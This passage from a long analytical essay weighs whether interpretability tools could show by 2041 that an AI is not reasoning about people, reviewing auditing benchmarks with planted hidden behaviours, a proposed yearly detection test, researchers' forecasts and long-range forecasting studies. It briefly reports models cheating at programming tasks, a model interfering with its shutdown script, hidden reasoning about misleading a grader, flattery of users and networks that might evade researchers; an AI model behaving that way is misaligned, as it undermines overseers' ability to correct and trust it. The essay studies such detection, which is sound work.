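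Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to use good evidence. For one model that cheated at programming tasks, the autoencoder displayed features for programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about code. Better agents might therefore raise the scores of existing tools. But all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agents would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

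*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison by controlling what an auditor can learn just by asking. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The rule used one to four of the ten facts in each case. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

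| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact in the input affects the decision. It improved predictions even when the model's explanation was false, whereas autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that several of the weaker tools mostly detected which facts were present, while relevance patching detected which ones mattered, which is the difference between levels 1 and 2. The models are small and their rules simple, so the result may not carry over to larger models.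 The gain was about five percentage points, and an auditor would hope for more under such favourable conditions.

### Is any series long enough to extrapolate?

No series of measurements is long or stable enough to support a forecast for 2041. The circuit benchmark is about eighteen months old, and the auditing games differ in their models, auditors and rules for success. Two variables from the table, tested with the same model, contest and scoring rule, show how misleading a trend could be. Between April and November 2025, the best score for identifying a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. At that rate, it would reach 100% by about May 2027. For the carried one, the best new method scored one point lower than the old best, so the same calculation would predict that the score will never reach 100%.

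Nobody knows which variable better indicates how a model represents its overseers. People's tastes might be as easy to find in a model as countries are, or the model might not store tastes in any one place.

Changes in how researchers build the test models can also make later measurements incomparable with earlier ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food. Models given the same habit showed it about equally often, but when they tried four tools, including activation oracles and the J-lens, they found large differences in how easily the tools could detect it.

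The habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a realistic stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. No ranking of training methods held across all the habits and tools. If next year's auditors scored 20 points higher, the tools might have improved, or the organisers might have planted the habits in a way that made them easier to find.

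### A yearly test for this forecast

A direct test would need physics problems that a model can solve either by doing the physics or by predicting a person's behaviour. Researchers could build such a test from existing methods.

Every problem would come with a note about an examiner's habits. For half of the problems, that examiner would write the answer key, so a model could earn marks by predicting her answers. For the other half, a computer would calculate the key, so the note wouldn't help. The organisers would train some models on problems with useful notes, and others on the same problems with the notes shuffled so they were useless. A detector that responded only to mentions of the examiner would then raise false alarms on models that had learned to ignore her.

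The problem must have the same answer whether the model works out the physics or predicts the examiner's answer, so that the answer does not reveal which it did. Suppose a block slides 9.8 metres down a smooth slope of 30 degrees, and the note describes an examiner who always forgets friction. Both methods give 2.0 seconds. The organisers would also secretly run a version with a rough slope, where friction lengthens the true time to 2.5 seconds but her answer key still gives 2.0. If the model answers 2.0 on that version, and changes to 2.5 when the note describes a more careful examiner, it is using information about the examiner. The examiners in the test should have habits that never appeared in training, so that a memorised rule about friction would not be enough.

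The auditors would see only the first version of each problem and would have to clear or refuse to clear each run. The organisers would report two figures:

- miss rate = cleared runs that used the examiner / all runs that used the examiner
- false-alarm rate = runs refused despite no sign of such use / all runs with no sign of such use

The false-alarm rate might be slightly too high, because a model can think about the examiner without changing its answer, even in the twin. The miss rate doesn't have this problem, but measuring it takes thousands of cases, as in the third question for 2041.

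One team of auditors should see only the models' text, and another should also see the models' internals, so that the difference between the teams' scores measures how much the internals help. When planting the reasoning, the organisers should include the training methods that hid habits best in Szablewski and colleagues' study.

To keep results comparable from year to year, researchers should also run last year's tools on this year's models, and this year's tools on a sealed set of old models. Suppose the old tools missed 10% of cases on last year's models and miss 20% on this year's, while the new tools miss 10% on this year's. The reported miss rate would stay at 10%, but the tools would have improved enough to offset the harder test.

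Success on small models would be evidence for level 2. To get evidence for level 3, the organisers would need a developer to let them train and inspect a frontier model. Planted reasoning may be easier to detect than reasoning that develops by itself, so a low miss rate alone would not establish success, but a persistently high one would be strong evidence against the forecast. An annual test starting in 2027 would produce fourteen results by the deadline in February 2041.

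## Why do researchers disagree about the pace?

Researchers who know the same tools and have read the same papers expect very different amounts of progress in the next ten years. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much AI systems will speed up the work. They also have different achievements and deadlines in mind, so two people who seem to contradict each other may both be right.

### How soon does Anthropic expect success?

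The boldest forecast with a date comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again to check whether the correction worked. Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years on its current course, or between 2030 and 2035. He gave no probability. He also announced Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

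His strongest evidence was the speed of recent progress. In the year before he wrote, researchers had learned to identify millions of concepts in a model and to trace how it reached an answer. But he acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. By that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

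One good year is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. The 2027 goal of catching "most" problems is also hard to judge, because "most" could mean 55% or 95%. At 55%, an overseer who relied on the tool would miss nearly half of the problems.

In October 2026, Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, and described interpretability as an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. The company did not claim to have met its 2027 goal for interpretability, and public evidence suggests that the goal is still some way off. In the AuditBench study, tools that used a model's internals helped an AI auditor only slightly, even on the easiest group of models.

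Even a working scanner might not settle whether Garrabrant's forecast is right. A tendency to lie affects many runs, so a scanner has many chances to detect it, but a model might reason about an engineer's taste in only one run out of a thousand. A developer could therefore know that a model is generally honest without knowing whether it considered the engineer while drawing a particular bridge. The scan Amodei describes would be a great advance at levels 1 and 2, but it would reach level 3 only if it also worked on single runs.

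### Do networks have a short description?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the field is taking the right approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to explaining a network from its smallest parts upwards, through neurons and circuits. They compare networks with the weather and the human mind, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up each neuron's contribution.

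Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is that leading models are probably too large for a short explanation to capture what they do. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can easily hold in mind takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If so short an explanation were enough, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The two also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018. If simple rules were enough to determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

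An explanation short enough to understand has to leave a lot out, starting with the unusual cases that fit no simple rule. These are often the cases in which a system does harm. If a system occasionally reasons about people while working on a physics problem, that is the kind of exception a short summary would omit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. The study of Chinchilla's multiple-choice circuit took months and produced only a partial explanation. Hendrycks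 and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that safety plans should assume the approach will fail.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 account of the field, describes the mood of 2024 and 2025 similarly. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to seemingly unrelated text.

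The argument from size is much stronger against summarising a whole model than against explaining one answer. A paragraph can explain why it rained in one town on one afternoon, even though it couldn't describe the world's weather. Nobody has to remember the whole explanation either. Engineers work on operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code by looking up the part they need. However, an auditor who wants to show that a model did not think about people has to consider every part that might have affected its answer. Researchers have already reached levels 1 and 2 in narrow settings without a short description of any whole model, so the dispute is mainly about levels 3 and 4.

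Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by the company's Eric Ho, argues that models are simpler than they look. Some language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by rotation. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, represents species in a way that lets researchers recover their places on the tree of life. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in optimism, though Ho acknowledges that "success is not guaranteed" and gives no date. His examples are also favourable, because arithmetic and the tree of life both had short descriptions before anyone trained a model on them, and there may be no short description of people's tastes and habits.

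In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answers several kinds of sceptic, including those who think that good models must be impossible to interpret. He argues that a network should be easier to understand than a living thing because it is a closed, deterministic system that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Goodfire makes the same comparison and adds that researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which no biologist can do.

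Full access to a network is a good reason to expect steady discoveries, but a weaker reason to expect researchers to establish that a particular kind of reasoning is absent. Biologists have learned a great deal about the brain, but they cannot confirm that a particular person did not think of an elephant this morning. Full access removes the difficulty of measuring a network, but the measurements may still be long and hard to understand.

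Potts also rejects the complaint that interpretability has produced nothing useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus designed a better image network by using a new method for tracing such a network's decisions. The later discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns it has seen before, led to improvements in another family of models. It is hard to call these returns "roughly nonexistent", but they mostly made models more capable rather than easier to oversee.

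Leo Gao, the lead researcher on OpenAI's sparse models, still aims to understand networks completely, though he doubts that anyone will do so by 2028. In an online discussion of this aim, one participant had set up a prediction market on the 2028 date, partly to learn whether the research was worth pursuing. Another also expected no success by then, but thought the date was the wrong test because rigorous work on small models can reveal how networks arrange their activations. Researchers can use that knowledge to correct the assumptions behind tools such as sparse autoencoders. Someone can therefore expect slow progress and still think that full understanding is the right target.

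Researchers could test the argument from size by measuring how much longer an explanation gets as they demand more accuracy. Suppose ten pages explain a bridge-design model's behaviour in all but 10% of cases. If every tenfold cut in the exceptions made the explanation ten times longer, reducing them to one in a million would take a million pages. If every tenfold cut added only ten pages, it would take 60. Researchers could start with Gao's sparse circuits, because they can explain them almost completely. Rapid growth should worry the optimists, while slow growth that continued in larger models would answer much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument.

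Hendrycks and Hiscott do favour one way of looking inside a model, representation engineering, which starts from patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped to develop the method, so he too has a stake in the debate. He and Hiscott point out that a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active rather than tracing thoughts neuron by neuron, so a scanner for AI might look more like representation engineering. The method would count as transparency in Garrabrant's broad sense, but it has the same difficulty as an ordinary probe in showing that something is absent.

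### Is partial understanding enough?

DeepMind's Neel Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when he spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he thought this goal was probably no longer realistic. He used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormous deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal". In Wiblin's summary, reading 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help people muddle through if other methods fill the gaps.

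Nanda doubts that any single method, whether it examines behaviour or internals, will give high confidence about superintelligent systems, because people rarely achieve such confidence about complex systems in unpredictable situations. He compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a fault gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up.

Nanda's best evidence is how much simple methods can already do. DeepMind's team investigated a model that sometimes interfered with a script meant to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems. Nanda worried that the model was protecting itself, but his colleague read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about what its operator wanted. In some runs, it reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if it was shut down. In others, it considered whether the script was the real puzzle. When the researchers told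 the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped interfering altogether.

The case is close to Garrabrant's problem because the model was apparently reasoning about a person's wishes during a mathematical task. The change of instructions supports that interpretation without the researchers needing to examine the model's activations, although it does not prove that the written reasoning was complete.

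Nanda also gave Wiblin an example of why he distrusts neat explanations. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. But if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might also answer Rome. The edit had probably made "Rome" override other answers without replacing the original fact. Similarly, developers who tried to delete a model's knowledge of people might only suppress it, and it could come back.

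If a tool can read only some of a model's concepts, whether it can support a claim that a concept is absent depends on whether its misses are independent, as with several AI checkers. Suppose a tool reads nine in ten of a model's concepts, and the model uses the concept of an engineer's taste at three points in a run. If the misses were random, the tool would miss all three only once in a thousand such runs, but a tool that can never read that concept would miss them every time. Probes and sparse autoencoders both consistently miss some concepts.

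So partial reading is enough for levels 1 and 2, but not for level 3 by itself. Other methods could help if they miss different things. Shah would probably accept such a combination, since he argued in 2021 that good oversight could keep a system that knows about people from manipulating them. Garrabrant's ban on thinking about people leaves less room for error, because a single blind spot could let a forbidden thought through.

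Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, admits that he has no success story on safety. He discusses a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and background instructions, without finding a circuit that caused it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term. But he would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise.

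His admission is now somewhat out of date. In 2026, Anthropic examined a model's internals and found reasoning, absent from its output, about how to mislead a grader, which is the sort of case he was looking for. To show that partial reading is enough, researchers would need several such methods to catch nearly all the faults an independent team had planted, including kinds the auditors had never seen. If different methods kept missing the same faults, the case for full understanding would be stronger.

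### How much will AI speed up the research?

If AI systems can do most of the research, the pace of the past decade is a poor guide to the next one. A dispute over a 2026 scenario shows how much people's expectations differ.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI down. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. The dates therefore reflect what the authors think could happen under their plan, not a forecast of what will happen by default.

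In the scenario, AI systems do much of the interpretability research. In 2035, reading models' internals begins to work significantly better than watching what they do. Researchers can then often tell whether an AI is lying and sometimes trace the thinking behind a decision. Lie detectors become reliable in 2037, and by 2038 there are standard procedures for training an AI to be honest.

A critic on an online forum thought 2035 was much too late. In the scenario, AI has taken over so much work by 2033 that only half of American citizens have jobs, but the critic expected AI to transform interpretability research well before then. The scenario also implies that, without government action, AI could have set off an explosion in its own abilities around 2029 or 2030. The critic argued that an AI capable of that could surely help a great deal with understanding models.

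The critic also argued that the field is very young. It is six years old if counted from 2020, when the critic says Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and 2035 is another nine years away. For several of those six years, only a handful of people worked on it. The critic guessed that growing human interest alone would produce 1.5 to 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's entire history. With help from AI, the critic's guess rose to 4 to 80 times.

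The field's age depends on when one starts counting. Hendrycks and Hiscott start with methods for image networks, including one from 2015, and see more than a decade of effort that has produced little. Goodfire sees a new field with fewer than 150 full-time researchers, by Ho's best guess in 2025. The number of people matters more than the number of years, so Goodfire and the critic have the stronger argument. But a larger field doesn't necessarily solve its hardest problem sooner.

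The critic's figures imply that AI would multiply progress by about 3 at the low end (4 divided by 1.5) and about 13 at the high end (80 divided by 6). But work that people still do at their old speed, such as checking explanations, limits the gain. A 13-fold gain is possible only if such work makes up no more than a thirteenth of the total, or about 8%, and checking alone could easily exceed that. A threefold gain is possible only if it makes up no more than a third.

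Another participant, replying to the critic, had lower expectations. They considered reading models' internals "a bit useful" in mid-2026 and, under the scenario's assumptions, expected it to be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035. They agreed that the scenario probably understated how useful the methods would be by 2035, but did not expect most of the value to come from tracing mechanisms in detail. A third participant would not be surprised if AI became better than people at most of this research within a year or two. None of these guesses includes a measure of usefulness, so people who disagree could each claim that the same events proved them right.

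The effect of a multiple such as 4 or 80 also depends on whether it refers to the amount of research or to what the research achieves. Suppose that today's tools miss 20% of the runs in which a model reasons about people, and that every doubling of the field's total work cuts the miss rate by a fifth. Adding four times the past work would lower the miss rate to about 12%, and adding 80 times would lower it to about 5%. If every doubling halved the miss rate instead, the results would be 4% and about 0.25%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the miss rate falls as work accumulates, but that could matter as much as the amount of research.

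To pass the third question for 2041, auditors have to catch all 3,000 planted cases, so their miss rate would have to be well below 0.1%. At the slower rate, even reaching 0.1% would take about 14 million times as much work as the field has done so far, and at the faster rate it would take 200 times as much. A new idea could also reduce the miss rate suddenly, which no such curve would predict.

So far, AI agents have done best where a program can score each attempt. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did much worse on open-ended questions. Goodfire says it already uses automated agents for interpretability research, with promising results, but it sells such research and so has a reason to view the results favorably.

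The critic's view would gain support if agents invented a method that clearly reduced the miss rate on a sealed test and that people could confirm quickly. Slower forecasts would look more plausible if agents produced thousands of explanations but the miss rate hardly changed. Faster research would help at every level, but at level 4 overseers would have to rely on AI agents whose work they could not fully check and which might share the faults of the model they were studying.

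### In time for what?

Garrabrant's forecast has a date, but many interpretability researchers measure their progress against the arrival of very capable AI. Amodei wrote of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, several years before the earliest date for his scanner. Even if the scanner arrived by 2035, as he bet it would, it could be too late. He therefore supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, since a lead of one or two years might give democracies time to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems.

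Nanda's pessimism is also about timing. He told Wiblin that the technical and practical barriers to full understanding were too great to overcome before competition pushed companies to deploy AI of human level or beyond. That prediction has little bearing on what researchers could achieve by 2041. If such systems arrive in 2030, researchers would still have more than ten years to finish the work, perhaps with those systems' help.

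Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about the race. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that people were not going to solve these problems in time. The plan in *AI 2040* is meant to give them more time.

A slowdown would help Garrabrant's forecast in one way. In the scenario, AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks around 2035, and governments then nearly stop it from becoming more intelligent. Auditors could spend years studying models of roughly constant ability instead of starting again with each new generation, which would make level 3 much easier to reach. Level 4 would be harder to test because superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Depending on the month it arrives, auditors might have a year or less to examine it before the deadline of 28 February 2041.

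The disagreement about deadlines therefore matters most at level 4. A yearly test could give both sides evidence if the organisers always used the newest frontier models. If the miss rate fell even as the models improved, interpretability would be advancing faster than the models. If it fell only on old models, success by 2041 would still be possible but would probably come too late to be of much use.

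The table lists the claims that are still open, apart from the survey questions for 2028 and 2043. The last column gives the nearest of the four levels.

| Source | Claim | Date | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Interpretability will reliably detect most problems in models (a goal) | 2027 | 1 and 2 |
| Gao | Researchers probably won't fully understand a model | By 2028 | 3 |
| Critic of *AI 2040* | The field will make 4 to 80 times its whole past progress | 2029 | None |
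| Reply to the critic | Reading internals will be modestly useful, then very useful, if the scenario holds | 2029 and 2035 | 1 and 2 |
| Amodei | A scan will find a wide range of problems even in very advanced AI | 2030–2035 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| AI Futures Project | Reading internals will clearly beat watching behaviour, if governments follow the plan | 2035 | 2 |
| AI Futures Project | Lie detectors for AI will be reliable, if governments follow the plan | 2037 | 3, perhaps 4 |
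| Nanda | Full understanding won't come before companies deploy human-level AI | None | 3 |

Reliable lie detection would make it easier to show that an AI was not reasoning about people. An auditor could ask the bridge-design model whether it had considered the engineer's taste, then use the detector to check whether its answer was honest. One reviewer of the scenario gave such detectors about a 70% chance of becoming reliable in time, but worried about AI systems that sincerely hold false beliefs about themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was mistaken about how it had added two numbers. If the bridge-design model were similarly mistaken about whether it had thought about the engineer, its answer could pass the lie detector and still be wrong.

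## How far can a forecast over twenty years be trusted?

Some forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead have been accurate, and most of those were about technologies that were already improving steadily or events with well-understood causes. Whether people will be able to tell what an AI is reasoning about is harder to forecast, because nobody has a long trend to extend or an earlier success to learn from. Forecasters can use the record of long-range forecasting to find weaknesses in an estimate for 2041, but they can't derive the estimate from it.

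### How accurate were old forecasts of new technology?

The most encouraging evidence comes from military research. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts of the technology of 2020 from five sources, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology had arrived, meaning that someone had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use. Forecasts could earn partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

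Kott and Perconti also cite a much less encouraging study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. But that study used a different rule. Each forecast named a year, and the event had to occur within 30% of the forecast period on either side of it. By that rule, Garrabrant's guess would succeed only if a method arrived between 2035 and 2047, so a breakthrough in 2032 would count as a failure. Kott and Perconti's rule suits his forecast better because it requires only that something exist by a certain date.

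The study's score of 0.76 probably makes the forecasters look better than they were, though. The study left out statements that were too vague to judge, and nobody knows how many of the 81 an uninformed guesser would have got right. It also turned cautious statements ("possible, if the research succeeds") into flat predictions, so we can't tell from the score whether the forecasters knew which of their ideas were doubtful. But the timing worked against the forecasters, because the study appeared in July 2018 and some technologies may have arrived in the remaining two years.

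The type of technology mattered a great deal. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967. No measure of interpretability has been tracked for long enough to show such a trend, so the higher figure may not apply to interpretability, even though it is closer to computing than to weapons or vehicles.

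### When is a forecast too vague to score?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He concluded that we can learn little from them about the accuracy of long-range forecasting, partly because so many were vague. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but we can't tell whether it was right because it didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 was specific enough to check.

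Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. Often nobody had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. He thought that even the systematic studies, including Kott and Perconti's and Fye's, had many of these problems. As might be expected of a passing remark, Garrabrant's guess has most of them too.

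Betting on a question doesn't help if the question is unclear. Manifold has a market called *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, about the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The rules exclude partial answers, and the market resolves "yes" only when researchers broadly agree that they understand the model. It stood at 33% in April 2026, which should be the chance that they ever will. Someone who read only the title would think that researchers had already solved a third of the problem.

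Even that reading is uncertain, because one passage in the rules requires researchers to understand the majority of the model's computations, while another requires them to understand its operations fully. The rules also set no deadline and describe no way to resolve the market "no", so people who bet against success could wait indefinitely for their winnings. One commenter pointed out that the question in the title differs from the one in the description, and suggested starting a different market. Only eight people appear to have traded, so the price would be weak evidence of expert opinion even if the rules were clear.

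A better question would specify a test, a score and a date. An example is: "By the end of 2030, will a published explanation of GPT-2 correctly predict, in at least 95% of 1,000 cases, how the model's next word changes when an independent team edits its weights?" Traders might still disagree widely about the answer, but they would understand the question in the same way.

### What could political experts see 25 years ahead?

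The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking forecasters for the probabilities of clearly defined events. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change or particular regions would secede.

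The table gives average Brier scores (0 is perfect) for the 25-year forecasts. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened, is a tough standard because nobody could have known it in advance.

| Subject | Always predicting the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists clearly did best on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders. Tetlock's team discussed the reason in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators. One commentator, Treisman, had suggested that long-range forecasts work when the causes of an event are regular. To build a bomb, a country needs certain technology and a strong enough motive, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for many reasons, which vary from place to place.

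The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They deliberately chose things that seldom change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons, and AI is changing much faster than that.

Specialists in 1988 could also study countries that had already built a bomb and others that had given up. Nobody has ever supported an absence claim for a frontier model, so researchers don't know what evidence would be enough. They do know that auditors would need, among other things, a trustworthy estimate of how many cases their tools miss. If that estimate were still missing in 2038, a forecaster would have good reason to assign a lower probability to success by 2041.

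### Can anyone extend a trend to 2041?

Forecasters can also extend a past trend and calculate how wrong the result is likely to be. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted a formula to the data up to an earlier date, then compared its predictions with the actual costs after that date.

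The best formula was Wright's law, in which the cost falls by the same proportion every time total production doubles. Moore's law, in which the cost falls by the same proportion every year, did nearly as well. The assumption that every doubling of research cuts a detector's miss rate by a fifth is a version of Wright's law.

The errors grew in a fairly regular way as the forecasts looked further ahead. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom after 11 years, and nearly 28 times the bottom after 21. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the distribution of such errors and tested it on 53 technologies,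 so a forecaster can state the uncertainty of a forecast along with the forecast itself.

Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law adds little confidence to a forecast. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when Moore's law makes a large error, Wright's law is likely to make a large error in the same direction.

Very little of this carries over to Garrabrant's question. Nagy's team could include a technology only if its unit had kept the same function throughout and the data covered at least ten years without a gap. Interpretability has no such unit, because each new method tends to come with its own measure. If researchers started a yearly test in 2027, they would have their tenth result in 2036, about five years before the deadline. They could then make a reasonable short-range forecast, but not the twenty-year one that Garrabrant attempted.

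A cost record begins only once somebody can make the product, so it can help predict how cheap solar panels will become but not when the first one will work. Reaching level 3 would be more like making the first panel, and forecasts of breakthroughs may be much less reliable than forecasts of falling costs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* rates the breakthrough forecasts of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* as poor, and suggests that the magazine relied too much on the idea that new technologies grow out of scientific advances. The study recommends watching for steady improvement in components such as computer chips instead. For interpretability, the equivalent would be a steady fall in the miss rates of particular tools on sealed tests.

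### Does "twenty years" mean a date?

People sometimes name a number of years to express how hard a problem seems. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander discusses "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about 30 years away. He tested a milder version by comparing surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 that asked when AI would reach the same 32 milestones. The median date was three years later in the second survey. It should have stayed the same, unless there was news, if the researchers had real dates in mind, and moved six years later if they were only expressing difficulty.

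This habit can make a forecaster look good or bad by luck. By Alexander's grading, the 2016 group predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 group had seen six more years of progress, yet it predicted nine milestones too late and none too early. One of the nine, an AI that can explain its choice of moves in a computer game, is close to interpretability. The first group expected this in 2026 and the second in 2031, but Alexander counts it as achieved in 2022. A fluent explanation can be false, so this milestone is much easier than finding out what the AI computed.

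Wording also changed the answers. The 2016 survey described human-level AI in two ways that its organiser considered equivalent, and the median answers were 2061 and 2138.

Garrabrant's estimate of twenty years may have been partly a way of saying "very hard but not hopeless". We could find out by asking him again. If he still said 2041, he probably had a date in mind. If he moved the date to 2046 without new evidence, he probably used the number to express difficulty, and the deadline would deserve less weight.

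### Would complete access to a network be enough?

In 1986, biologists published a complete map of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Forty years later, which is twice Garrabrant's forecast period, nobody can fully explain the worm's behaviour. A sceptic might reasonably doubt that researchers will do better with a network that has billions of weights.

A wiring diagram of a nervous system shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs, and neuroscientists can't yet measure this for every neuron. But an artificial neural network's weights and program specify every response exactly, and researchers can copy the network and rerun it with a single number changed.

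A second example suggests that these advantages are not enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the chip from an early Atari games console. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Like a neural network, the chip could be read exactly, copied and rerun.

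Researchers removed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time to see which of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because only that game needed the simple job they did, such as part of an addition. A careless researcher might have concluded that one of these transistors was specifically for Donkey Kong. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with a unit whose removal damages a model's answers about people, because the unit might just help to keep track of objects.

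An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods had found interesting structure but had not revealed how the chip processes information, something most electrical engineering students learn.

The experiment is good evidence that full access doesn't guarantee understanding, but weaker evidence that networks will stay mysterious, because people do understand this chip. The methods failed partly because the researchers studied the chip only while it ran three complicated games. They thought simpler programs, each using one function, would have made the removals more informative. Interpretability researchers can already choose simple inputs, and they can replace one piece of content with another instead of just breaking parts. For example, swapping "Texas"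 for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed far more about the model than a failure to answer would have.

Other differences make networks harder to understand than the worm or the chip. Engineers designed the chip in separate modules and knew what each was for, so an explanation of it can be checked against the design, but no such design exists for a trained network. Biologists have studied the same species of worm for decades, whereas developers replace their frontier models every few months. A network could also learn to evade the people studying it, which a worm or a chip cannot do.

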